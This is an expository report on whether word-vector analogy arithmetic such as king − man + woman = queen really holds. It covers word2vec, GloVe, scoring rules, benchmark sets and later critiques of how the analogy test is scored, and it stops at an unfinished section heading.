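# Word Analogies as Vector Arithmetic: How Far "King − Man + Woman = Queen" Holds

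## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the analogy test

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents one word. Most word vectors have between 50 and 300 entries, according to *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). A program computes them from a large body of text, called a corpus, without a dictionary, and words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Engineers have used word vectors as input for machine translation, information retrieval and question answering.

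Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that word vectors also obey a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for man from the vector for king and adding the vector for woman gives a result very close to the vector for queen. Their vectors came from a neural network that they had trained to predict the next word in broadcast news. They explained the result by claiming that all pairs of words in the same relation, such as male to female or singular to plural, differ by the same vector. How far that is true depends a good deal on how the claim is interpreted.

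### How a word gets its vector

Every method rests on the distributional hypothesis, proposed by the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Coffee* and *tea* both appear near *cup*, *hot* and *drink*, so a program can place them close together using only these shared contexts.

The most literal way to use the idea is to count how often each other word in a corpus appears near a given word, say within two words on either side. These counts form a very long vector with one entry for each possible neighbour, most of them zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, built vectors of this kind from 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and kept a separate entry for each of the four window positions, so each vector had about 758,000 entries,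 of which 1,595 were nonzero on average.

The other way to learn word vectors is to train a model to predict words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two small models that Google then released as the word2vec software. Continuous bag-of-words averages the vectors of the neighbouring words and predicts the word in the middle, while skip-gram uses the middle word to predict its neighbours. Computing a proper probability for each prediction would require a sum over the whole vocabulary, which has between a hundred thousand and ten million terms. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling to avoid that sum. Most later work on analogies uses skip-gram with negative sampling.

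1. The program gives every word two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the centre of a window and one for its role as a neighbour (a context word).
2. It moves through the text and collects real pairs of centre word and neighbour. In "the king took the throne", king pairs with took.
3. For each real pair it draws k noise words at random from the vocabulary and pairs them with the same centre word.
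4. It computes the dot product of the two vectors in each pair: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns that into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the pair came from the text.
5. It adjusts the vectors slightly, so that this probability rises for the real pair and falls for the noise pairs.

For a centre vector w, a neighbour vector c and noise vectors n₁ to n_k, each training step increases log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · n_k). After training, the user normally keeps the centre vectors and discards the others.

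Mikolov and his co-workers settled two further details by trial and error. The program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of very common words, because "the" near "France" is much less informative than "Paris" near "France". With the usual setting, it skips about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text.

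GloVe, the main rival to word2vec, goes back to counting but keeps the short vectors. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulate X_ij, the number of times word j occurs near word i in the entire corpus, with distant neighbours counting for less. They then look for vectors w_i and c_j, plus one adjustable constant per word (b_i and d_j), that make

w_i · c_j + b_i + d_j ≈ log X_ij

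as nearly true as possible in the least-squares sense. Each squared error carries a weight, which is 1 for pairs that occur at least 100 times and (X_ij/100)^(3/4) for rarer ones. Pairs that never occur get weight zero, which is convenient, since log 0 does not exist and between 75 and 95 per cent of the table is empty. The final vector for a word is the sum of its two vectors. Pennington and colleagues arrived at this form from an argument about ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, and they had analogies in mind from the start. For them, "king is to queen as man is to woman" ought to appear in the space as the equation king − queen = man − woman.

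word2vec is different in this respect. Its training objective has no term that rewards analogies, and Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, stress that the ability emerges anyway, as a by-product of learning which words occur together.

### Pointwise mutual information

What do the dot products converge to? The answer involves a much older statistic, pointwise mutual information or PMI. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

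PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ].

Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs of word and neighbour. King is the word in 2,000 of them and throne is the neighbour in 1,000. If the two were independent, we would expect 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs of king with throne. If the corpus actually has 40, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 20 and the PMI is ln 20, about 3.0. With exactly 2 pairs the PMI would be 0, and with only 1 it would be ln 0.5, about −0.7.

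In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot product is best for each pair under skip-gram with negative sampling. The same invented counts show why the answer has to be PMI with a correction. Let k be 5. Over the whole corpus the program meets king with throne 40 times as a real pair. Noise sampling produces the same pair about 5 × 2 = 10 times. The best single probability to assign to it is therefore 40/50, or 0.8, and the dot product that σ turns into 0.8 is ln 4, about 1.39. That is the PMI of 3.0 minus ln 5, which is 1.61. In general

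w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

(Levy and Goldberg's derivation draws noise words by plain frequency. Using the 3/4 power changes the PMI formula slightly.) With all the word vectors in one table and all the context vectors in another, multiplying the two tables gives a table of PMI values, each lowered by log k. Splitting a table into two smaller ones that multiply to give it is called factorisation, so Levy and Goldberg say that word2vec implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix. The prediction method and the counting method use the same statistics.

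The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the rest. Vectors with a few hundred entries are too short for a table with nearly 190,000 rows and as many columns. Pairs that never occur also have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match. Training therefore only approximates the result, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. On Wikipedia with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that the training objective was 31.4 per cent away from its optimum for vectors of 100 entries and 7.4 per cent away for vectors of 1,000. Karkada and colleagues add that models used in practice never meet the length condition, and that word2vec's approximation is not the ordinary least-squares one. A proof that analogies hold for exact PMI therefore does not automatically apply to trained vectors.

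### Offsets, angles and the scoring rule

Researchers write an analogy question as a : a* :: b : b*, read "a is to a* as b is to b*". The program gets the first three words and has to find b*. In the famous example, a is man, a* is woman, b is king and b* is queen. The offset of a pair is the difference between its two vectors, o_a = a* − a for the first pair and o_b = b* − b for the second. If the two offsets were equal, b + a* − a would equal b*, and the four vectors would form the corners of a parallelogram. Psychologists had already used this parallelogram to model human analogies in 1973.

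Real offsets are never exactly equal, so the landing point b + a* − a falls in empty space and one needs a rule for choosing a word near it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Length plays no part: (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1. The standard scoring rule, which Levy and Goldberg named 3CosAdd, picks the word x with the highest value of

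cos(x, b + a* − a).

In their version of the test, Mikolov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, so synonyms were errors and a perfect score is probably impossible. They also excluded the three given words, a, a* and b, from the search, which turned out to affect the results a great deal.

An example with four axes shows the rule at work. The numbers are invented.

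| Word | Royal | Female | Human | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| queen | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

King − man + woman is (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0). Its cosine is about 0.98 with queen, 0.86 with king, 0.85 with woman and 0.68 with man, so the rule returns queen. The vector for queen is a little less royal and a good deal less female than this result.

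The axes of trained word vectors have no such labels. Word2vec training depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so there is no reason for the 17th number in a vector to mean royalty or anything else. The arithmetic does not need labels, because rotation also preserves the angles between vectors and the relationships between their offsets.

Levy and Goldberg also showed that 3CosAdd is less mysterious than it looks. If one first scales every vector to length 1, as is common practice, the rule picks the same word as

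cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

The analogy test scores each word by its similarity to king, minus its similarity to man, plus its similarity to woman. In the invented example queen scores 0.930 − 0.791 + 0.846 = 0.985, against 0.857 for king and 0.813 for woman. The largest term, 0.930, is the similarity of queen to king, and queen is already king's nearest neighbour in this tiny vocabulary without man and woman in the calculation. A correct answer can thus come mostly from within-pair similarity, the closeness of b and b* (here king and queen).

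One large term can also produce a wrong answer. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors gave Mosul, an Iraqi city. Mosul's similarity to Baghdad was 0.755, against 0.631 for Iraq, and this difference outweighed the small advantage Iraq had from being a country, like England.

### Three readings of the claim

Offsets cannot be exactly constant for every relation. Sacramento and San Diego are both in California, and subtracting each city's vector from California's gives the same offset only if the two cities have the same vector. The claim that offsets are constant must therefore be approximate, and it could mean at least three things. The names below are this report's own, since the literature has no settled terms for them.

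The nearest-word claim is the strong one, and it is what most people take from the king and queen example. The claim is that adding a relation's offset to a word's vector gives a point whose nearest word in the whole vocabulary is the right one, with no word excluded from the search. This is true in the invented example, where queen is closer to the result than king or woman is.

The parallel-offset claim is that correctly matched pairs of one relation have more parallel offsets than mismatched pairs do. It concerns only the directions of the offsets, not the point where the arithmetic lands. In the example, the offset from man to woman is (0, 0.8, 0, 0) and the offset from king to queen is (−0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0). Their lengths differ, but the cosine between them is 0.96. Pairing man with queen and king with woman instead lowers the cosine to −0.18. Levy and Goldberg describe a scoring rule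 built on this idea, PairDirection, which chooses the x that maximises cos(x − b, a* − a), regardless of how far x is from b.

Parallel offsets are neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer on the analogy test. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, explains how the answer can be right without them. If *debug* and *debugging* are very close together, their offset is short, and adding it to *scream* hardly moves the point. The nearest word is then likely to be *screaming*, whatever the offset's direction. The search can also fail when the offsets are parallel, because many words may lie in roughly the right direction. Levy and Goldberg expected PairDirection to find feminine words for *man : woman :: king : ?*, but not necessarily royal ones.

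The weak claim, recoverability, is that some method can read the relation out of the vectors, not necessarily by adding an offset. The method might be a different scoring formula, or a small program that learns from examples how to map country vectors to capital vectors. The claim could be true even if there were no constant offset.

Any of the three claims would count as a general regularity only if it held across many kinds of relation beyond gender and capital cities, for rare words as well as common ones, and for vectors from different corpora and training methods. Exceptions would be tolerable if we could predict where they occur. The nearest-word claim requires high accuracy with a, a* and b allowed as answers. The parallel-offset claim requires direct measurements of offsets, compared with shuffled pairs as a control, because offsets can look parallel just because they all run from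 countries to cities. The recoverability claim requires a method that works on pairs it has not seen and finds the right capital for each country. A method that had learned only what capitals look like in general could return any capital for Norway.

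## The first benchmark results, 2013 to 2014

### The recurrent network and its two tests

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig claimed that each relation between words has one constant vector offset, and they tested this in two ways. For one test, they compiled 8,000 analogy questions, which researchers now call the MSR set, after Microsoft Research. All the questions concern word forms: *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*, *dog* is to *dog's* as *cat* is to *cat's*, and *work* is to *worked* as *accept* is to *accepted*. The program has to pick the fourth word of each analogy from its entire vocabulary.

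The other test came from SemEval-2012, a workshop where research groups try their programs on a common task. The test covers 79 semantic relations. Each has a few typical word pairs, usually three, and several dozen candidate pairs, which the program must rank by how well they fit the relation. For example, the relation between a recipient and an instrument has the typical pairs king : crown and police : badge. To rate wife : ring, the program scores it as the second half of two analogies, one beginning with each typical pair, and averages the scores, without having to search for a word.

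The recurrent network had taken about eight weeks to train on 320 million words, using a single processor. In a later comparison by Mikolov and colleagues, its 640-entry vectors answered 35 per cent of the MSR questions correctly, while a random guess would be right about once in 82,000 tries. On SemEval, the vectors beat the previous best systems, and combining them with other techniques later raised the rank correlation with the correct ordering by more than 50 per cent.

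These two successes came from different formulas. Levy and Goldberg established, through their own trials and by writing to the authors, that the 2013 paper used 3CosAdd for the MSR grammar questions and PairDirection for SemEval, without mentioning the switch. The SemEval result is therefore evidence about the directions of offsets between given word pairs, while the MSR result is evidence about which word is closest to the result of the arithmetic.

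### Building the Google set

The paper that introduced skip-gram came with a larger test. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations, classing five as semantic and nine as syntactic. They made questions by joining two pairs from the same list. The counts below are from Linzen.

| Relation | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Semantic* | | |
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece | 506 |
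| All capitals | Astana : Kazakhstan | 4,524 |
| City in state | Chicago : Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currency | Angola : kwanza | 866 |
| Man–woman | brother : sister | 506 |
| *Syntactic* | | |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland : Swiss | 1,599 |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice | 1,332 |
| Comparative | great : greater | 1,332 |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 1,560 |
| Superlative | easy : easiest | 1,122 |
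| Present participle | think : thinking | 1,056 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently | 992 |
| Plural verbs | work : works | 870 |
| Opposite | possibly : impossibly | 812 |

The test set has 19,544 questions, 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic. That total overstates the evidence, because the questions reuse a small number of word pairs. Each question joins two pairs, so a list of n pairs gives n × (n − 1) questions. The 1,332 plural questions need only 37 nouns (37 × 36). Each noun appears in 72 of them, so one badly trained vector can lead to errors in all 72. For the American cities, Mikolov and his co-workers had 68 pairs, enough for 4,556 questions, and drew about 2,500 at random. They included only single words, which left out places like New York.

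Just over half of the questions involve a country, state or city, including those about currencies and nationality adjectives. The man–woman relation, which made the arithmetic famous, accounts for 2.6 per cent. Because the overall score is an average over questions, those about capitals affect it about ten times as much as those about gender.

In *Word2Vec* (2016), Kenneth Church, a computational linguist then at IBM, also reported that every word in the set occurs in at least two of the four positions and that the whole set uses only 905 different words. The third word fixes the answer in 85 per cent of cases, and in others it narrows the choice. If it is Argentina, for example, the answer must be either Argentinean or peso. Church wrote a program that relies on these patterns and got 98.7 per cent right. Word2vec never sees the questions during training, so it does not exploit these patterns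 as his program did. But a conclusion drawn from this set alone, for instance that one scoring rule is slightly better than another, may hold only for its 905 words.

### Scores by model, vector length and corpus

To compare training methods, Mikolov and colleagues trained four models on the same 320 million words, with 640 entries per vector. They scored each model by its percentage of correct answers.

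| Model | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

The two simplest models, which have no hidden layer, did best on the grammar questions. One of them, Skip-gram, also scored more than twice as high as any other model on the semantic questions.

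Accuracy improved most when vector length and the amount of training text increased together. In tests of continuous bag-of-words on questions about common words, increasing the corpus from 24 million to 783 million words raised accuracy from 13.4 to 23.2 per cent for vectors of 50 entries and from 24.0 to 50.4 per cent for vectors of 600. The best skip-gram model, which had vectors of 1,000 entries and was trained on six billion words of Google News, reached 65.6 per cent on the full question set. Earlier word vectors from other groups scored between about 2 and 12 per cent, but they were much shorter and trained on about 6 to 160 times less text, so the gap cannot be attributed to the training method alone.

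In the same paper, Mikolov and his co-workers averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using a single pair's offset, and accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. If all pairs in a relation differed by exactly the same vector, one example would work as well as ten. The gain suggests that the offsets in a relation share a common part, but that each also differs considerably from the others in ways that averaging removes.

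Mikolov and colleagues extended the test to phrases in their follow-up paper on negative sampling. They joined frequent word combinations into single units and wrote 3,218 questions about newspapers, sports teams, airlines and company executives, such as Montreal : Montreal Canadiens :: Toronto : Toronto Maple Leafs. Their best model answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly after training on 33 billion words, and 66 per cent after training on six billion.

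"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" (2013) also considers the objection that skip-gram may favour linear arithmetic because the model is itself fairly linear. It replies that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve on the analogy test as the training data grows, which suggests that these networks prefer a linear structure too. The evidence it cites, from "Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" (2013), is thin. The recurrent vectors in that paper's tables improve from 12.7 to 24.6 per cent when their length increases from 80 to 640 entries, but the corpus is 320 million words both times.

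In 2014, Pennington and colleagues reported a record 75.0 per cent on the Google set for GloVe, using 300-entry vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. GloVe's lead was smaller when they trained it and a skip-gram model on the same six billion words, with 71.7 per cent for GloVe and 69.1 for skip-gram. Their skip-gram model also scored higher than Google's published 65.6 per cent, with vectors less than a third as long. They attributed this to the choice of corpus and to negative sampling and its settings.

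More training text did not always improve scores. GloVe scored 80.8 per cent on the semantic questions when trained on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia, but only 77.4 per cent when trained on that text plus 4.3 billion words of newswire. Pennington and his co-authors suspect that Wikipedia helps because it has thorough articles on most of the cities and countries in the test. Semantic scores on the Google set partly depend on how much geography the corpus contains.

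"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" (2014) also reports baselines that use no neural network. They start from a table of how often each word occurs near the 10,000 most frequent words, compressed to 300 columns with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the best short approximation to a large table. With raw counts, the resulting vectors solved 7.3 per cent of the analogies. With the square roots of the counts they solved 42.1 per cent, and with logarithms 60.1 per cent. The corpus and the compression were the same each time, so the differences came from how the counts were scaled. On a larger corpus of 42 billion words, the logarithm version solved only 49.2 per cent.

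### Three cosines and two other rules

Levy and Goldberg's rewriting of 3CosAdd as three similarities takes one line of algebra. When every vector has length 1, a dot product and a cosine are the same number. With v for b + a* − a,

cos(x, v) = x · (b + a* − a) / ‖v‖ = [cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)] / ‖v‖.

The length ‖v‖ is the same for every candidate x, so it cannot change which one wins.

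Church gives the values for *king* and *queen* in the vectors that Google released. *Queen* has a similarity of 0.65 to *king*, 0.32 to *woman* and 0.17 to *man*, so its score is 0.65 + 0.32 − 0.17 = 0.80, or 0.71 after division by ‖v‖. *Kings* is closer to *king*, at 0.71, but its similarity to *woman* is only 0.06, and its final score is 0.52. The *man* and *woman* terms therefore change the answer here, since a rule that looked only for the word closest to *king* would have chosen *kings*. They are not very reliable further down the list, where Church found that eight of the ten best candidates had the wrong gender or number.

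A sum of this kind has a weakness, which Levy and Goldberg illustrated with the question about London, England and Baghdad: one large similarity can swamp the others. They proposed to multiply instead. Their rule, 3CosMul, picks the x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + ε),

where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying is the same as adding logarithms, so a difference between two small similarities counts for as much as a proportional difference between two large ones. In their count vectors Mosul has a similarity of 0.244 to Baghdad, 0.031 to England and 0.031 to London, and Iraq has 0.206, 0.049 and 0.038. The sum favours Mosul, 0.244 to 0.217. The product favours Iraq, 0.259 to 0.236, because Iraq is about one and a half times as similar to England as Mosul is.

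Cosines between trained vectors can be negative, and multiplying negative values would give meaningless scores. Levy and Goldberg therefore replace each cosine c with (c + 1)/2 for such vectors. This moves the ratios between the values closer to 1, which weakens the correction. If one applies it to their published word2vec cosines for the same question, Mosul wins again, by about 0.87 to 0.83.

PairDirection, the rule used for the SemEval result, compares only the direction from b to x with the direction from a to a*. Levy and Goldberg ran all three rules on skip-gram vectors of 600 entries and on their count vectors, both built from the same Wikipedia text. The count vectors' entries are PMI values, with negative values set to zero. The scores are again percentages.

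| Rule | Vectors | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | skip-gram | 54.0 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| 3CosAdd | counts | 29.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| PairDirection | skip-gram | 9.3 | 14.5 | 44.8 |
| PairDirection | counts | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45.2 |
| 3CosMul | skip-gram | 59.1 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| 3CosMul | counts | 56.8 | 68.2 | 38.4 |

PairDirection is the best rule on SemEval but scores very low on the other two sets. Those sets require choosing among 189,533 words, and some distant word usually lies in the right direction. In SemEval, the two words of each candidate pair are already related and therefore close together, so the rule mainly has to compare directions. Offset directions are thus informative but far too weak to pick out a word by themselves. On the open questions, much of 3CosAdd's success comes from requiring the answer to be close to b.

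When a program got a verb question wrong, it was over ten times more likely to return the right verb in the wrong form than the wrong verb in the right form. Some wrong answers also came up repeatedly. On the questions about cities and states, the skip-gram vectors gave Fresno as a wrong answer 82 times, apparently because Fresno is a typical American place.

### Analogies from plain counts

The count vectors were built without training, yet they solve 45 per cent of the Google set with 3CosAdd and score slightly higher than skip-gram there with 3CosMul. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the regularities are already in the co-occurrence statistics, and that neural training preserves them remarkably well rather than creating them.

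Unlike vectors of 600 unlabelled numbers, count vectors also make it possible to look up what two words have in common. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for *queen* and *king* entry by entry. The largest products included those for *majesty* and *uncrowned* just before the word, and for several names of monarchs or dynasties just after it. For two capital cities, the shared neighbours included *embassy* and *consulate-general*. In these vectors, an aspect such as royalty is a set of neighbouring words that royal words share.

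With 3CosAdd, the rule that adds an offset, the count vectors score 18 to 25 points below skip-gram. They catch up only with 3CosMul, which does not compute a target point. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the relations can be recovered from counts, but weaker evidence that count vectors have the same regular geometry. The SemEval scores slightly strengthen the evidence for the second claim, because PairDirection does equally well there with both kinds of vector.

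Pennington and colleagues, however, found that 3CosMul did worse than 3CosAdd in almost all their experiments and that tables weighted by PMI did very poorly on analogies. Unlike Levy and Goldberg, they compressed their tables, which may explain the disagreement about PMI. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, offered a more general explanation for such conflicts. They traced much of the advantage of neural vectors to design choices and settings that bring similar gains when applied to count vectors. Once these were applied, they found no overall advantage for any one method.

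### From a test score to an expected property

The claim is more qualified in parts of the Google papers than their reputation suggests. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that "many" patterns correspond to linear translations, and called this somewhat surprising. The skip-gram paper lists sample answers from a model with 300-entry vectors, including copper : Cu :: uranium : plutonium and Japan : sushi :: France : tapas. Mikolov and colleagues estimated that such a list would score only about 60 per cent under the test's rules.

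Mikolov and his co-workers make stronger claims in the negative-sampling paper. They state that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word vector, and conclude that the vectors make "precise analogical reasoning" possible. The statement about Madrid omits a condition of their experiments, which exclude the three question words from the search. They also did not measure how parallel the offsets are. Their closest evidence was a plot of countries and capitals that projects 1,000-dimensional vectors onto two dimensions, which cannot show whether the offsets are parallel in the full space.

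Mikolov and colleagues believed that the analogy score should rise and fall with the usefulness of the vectors in applications. Pennington and colleagues made it their main test because it examines the structure of the space more closely than similarity ratings do. But in their own results, the analogy score was a poor guide to how well vectors worked as input to a program that finds names in news text, at least on the best-known test. HPCA vectors, made by other researchers, solved only 10.8 per cent of the analogies but scored 88.7 on that test, slightly above GloVe's 88.3. The compressed logarithmic counts solved 60.1 per cent of the analogies but scored 84.8, which is worse than the same program without any word vectors. GloVe did beat HPCA on the two other name-finding tests, and the vectors used for this task were shorter than those in the analogy test.

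Even so, by 2016 Linzen could describe the offset method as a standard evaluation tool, and consistent offsets as something researchers considered desirable in word vectors. Church attributes much of word2vec's success to the king and queen example. Anyone could download the program, along with the test questions, and watch it answer queen. The result was promising enough to attract people but left them plenty to improve. Kenyon-Dean's *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) gives the word2vec and GloVe papers over 25,000 citations between them. It also presents a new training method and reports that the resulting vectors have the "standard" linear properties for analogies.

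Church tested the released Google vectors on a different kind of analogy, using 190 questions from real SATs, the American college entrance test. He put them in the same format, so that the program had to complete, for example, *audacious* is to *boldness* as *sanctimonious* is to what. It found the expected word, in this case *hypocrisy*, 1 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for plural nouns. The task was harder for the program than for students, who chose from five answers rather than about 300,000 words, but even with 20 guesses per question it got only 10 per cent.

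## Tests of the scoring procedure: excluded words, baselines and reversed questions

In the invented four-word example, queen is easily the closest word to king − man + woman, partly because queen has 0 on the fourth axis, which covers everything except royalty, sex and humanity. Real words have plenty of meaning beyond those three. Queen is also a rock band, and Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) point out in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the band alone makes the difference between king and queen unlike the difference between man and woman. So suppose that queen has 0.8 on the fourth axis and nothing else changes.

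The result of the arithmetic is still (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0), but its cosine is now 0.860 with king, 0.853 with queen and 0.850 with woman, so the nearest word is king. The standard rule still returns queen because it excludes king, man and woman, leaving only queen in the four-word vocabulary.

The parallel-offset claim still holds after the change. The cosine between the man–woman and king–queen offsets drops from 0.96 to 0.52, compared with −0.13 when man is paired with queen and king with woman. Only the nearest-word claim fails, and the usual score does not show that failure.

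### Scores with the question words allowed

The default code of word2vec and gensim, a popular programming library for word vectors, both exclude the question words automatically. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) believe that few people in the field know this, and responses to an early version of their paper confirmed that impression.

Linzen measured what happens when the question's own words are allowed as answers. He used three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on the same text, a large collection of British web pages plus English Wikipedia. The sets differed only in their context windows, which were two, five or ten words on either side. The word nearest to b + a* − a was b in 93 per cent of cases, a* in 5 per cent and never a, so at most 2 per cent of the answers were correct.

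Other vectors score higher than that, but still poorly. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) tested the GloVe vectors released by Pennington and colleagues, and Nissim and colleagues tested the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a harder collection with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The scores below are percentages for 3CosAdd.

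| Vectors and test | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Google set | 71.9 | 19.4 |
| GloVe, MSR set | 61.6 | 11.9 |
| word2vec, Google set | 74 | 21 |
| GloVe, BATS | 26.1 | 6.0 |

When all words are allowed as answers, accuracy is about a quarter or less of the usual published score, which excludes the words in the question. The drop is smaller for 3CosMul, the rule that multiplies similarities. Nissim and colleagues report that its accuracy on the Google set with the word2vec vectors falls from 75 to 47 per cent.

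SemEval scores do not change in Schluter's test, because that task ranks given word pairs and involves no search, so there are no words to exclude.

The nearest-word claim is false for these vectors, but the correct word is often the second or third nearest. When Rogers and colleagues allowed the question words but accepted an answer anywhere among the three nearest words, accuracy on BATS rose from 6.0 to 34.0 per cent. For inflections, such as *student : students*, it rose from 10.5 to 72.2 per cent. In most inflection questions, then, the arithmetic ranks b first and the correct word second, or third behind b and a*.

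Researchers disagree about why b comes first. Rogers and colleagues, like Schluter, suspect that the offset is often too short to move the point away from b. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, find that offsets are about as long as the word vectors, and they attribute the result to the low similarity between the two offsets.

One can defend excluding the three given words because people do the same. Nobody asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" would answer "king". Linzen grants in a footnote that any human with a reasonable understanding of the task would probably rule out those words. But he argues that building such a rule into the solver probably raises the score and makes it doubtful that the score is evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

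That reply seems right. Excluding the question words would be fair in an exam for a program that solves analogies, but Mikolov and colleagues offered the scores as evidence that relations are constant offsets. A person rules out king because she understands the question, and the positions of the four vectors don't supply that understanding.

### Baselines that ignore the example pair

Excluding b leaves the search among words near b, where the expected answer may well be the closest one left. Linzen therefore asked how many questions a program could solve with less than the full formula. He compared four functions, each of which excludes a, a* and b and returns the remaining word with the highest cosine to a certain point.

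| Function | Point | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ADD (the same as 3CosAdd) | b + a* − a | nothing |
| IGNORE-A | b + a* | the first word |
| ONLY-B | b | the whole example pair |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | nothing, but it moves in the wrong direction |

For *debug : debugging :: scream : ?*, ONLY-B returns the nearest neighbour of *scream* and ignores the other two words. ADD-OPPOSITE adds the offset from *debugging* to *debug*, which should lead away from the *-ing* form. It can succeed only if the right answer is so close to *scream* that moving the wrong way does not matter.

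On plural nouns, ONLY-B answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly and ADD-OPPOSITE 45 per cent. According to Rogers and colleagues, adding the offset in the right direction scored only about 10 points higher than ONLY-B. A high score on plurals is therefore mainly evidence that a noun's singular and plural have similar vectors. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so most of the success there must come from the example pair.

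Across the whole Google set, with a window of five words, ADD scored 60 per cent, 36 points more than ONLY-B and 29 more than IGNORE-A. Each baseline score in the table below is ADD's score minus the lead that Linzen reports for that window size.

| Window (words on each side) | ADD | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B | Lead of ADD over ONLY-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 | 42 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 | 36 |
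| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 | 33 |

ADD beat the baselines on every relation, which is evidence that the example pair helps. The lead is also considerable, given that a random guess is almost never right. But a program that used only the word b, with no other information about the relation, would still score 24 per cent with the window of five, which is two-fifths of ADD's score.

The table also shows why the raw ADD score is a poor way to compare vectors. The vectors with a window of five have the highest score. Those with the smallest window have the lowest score but the largest lead over the baselines, so Linzen concludes that they offer the most evidence for consistent offsets.

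The averages also hide large differences between relations. On verb forms such as *decrease : decreases*, the smallest window scored 70 per cent and the largest 44. On American cities and their states, the largest scored 68 per cent and the smallest 42. For nationalities and common capitals, all three sets of vectors had similar ADD scores, but IGNORE-A accounted for much more of the accuracy with a window of ten than with a window of two.

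The king and queen question itself passes this kind of control, since ONLY-B would answer *kings* with the released Google vectors.

### Reversed questions

Linzen's other control reverses each question. *Debug : debugging :: scream : ?* becomes *debugging : debug :: screaming : ?*, with *scream* as the expected answer. This changes the sign of both offsets but not the similarity between them, since (−o_a) · (−o_b) = o_a · o_b. If accuracy depended only on how parallel the offsets are, it would be the same in both directions.

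Reversing the questions lowered accuracy for most relations, by 11 points on average. For American cities it fell from 69 to 17 per cent. *Chicago : Illinois :: Sacramento : ?* has one sensible answer, but the reversed question has many, because California has many cities and only Sacramento counts as correct.

That explanation does not account for the common capitals, where accuracy fell from 90 to 53 per cent even though each country has one capital. The Google set's questions go from capital to country, but Mikolov and colleagues' favourite illustration, Madrid − Spain + France, goes from country to capital, which is the harder direction for Linzen's vectors.

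ONLY-B, which never uses an offset, helps to explain the changes. Across relations, Linzen found a correlation of 0.72 between ONLY-B's gains or losses from reversal and ADD's. ADD tended to do better when the answer was easier to find by looking only near b. Linzen concludes that the standard test measures both how consistent the offsets are and how likely b* is to be the nearest neighbour of b.

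### Accuracy and the distance to the answer

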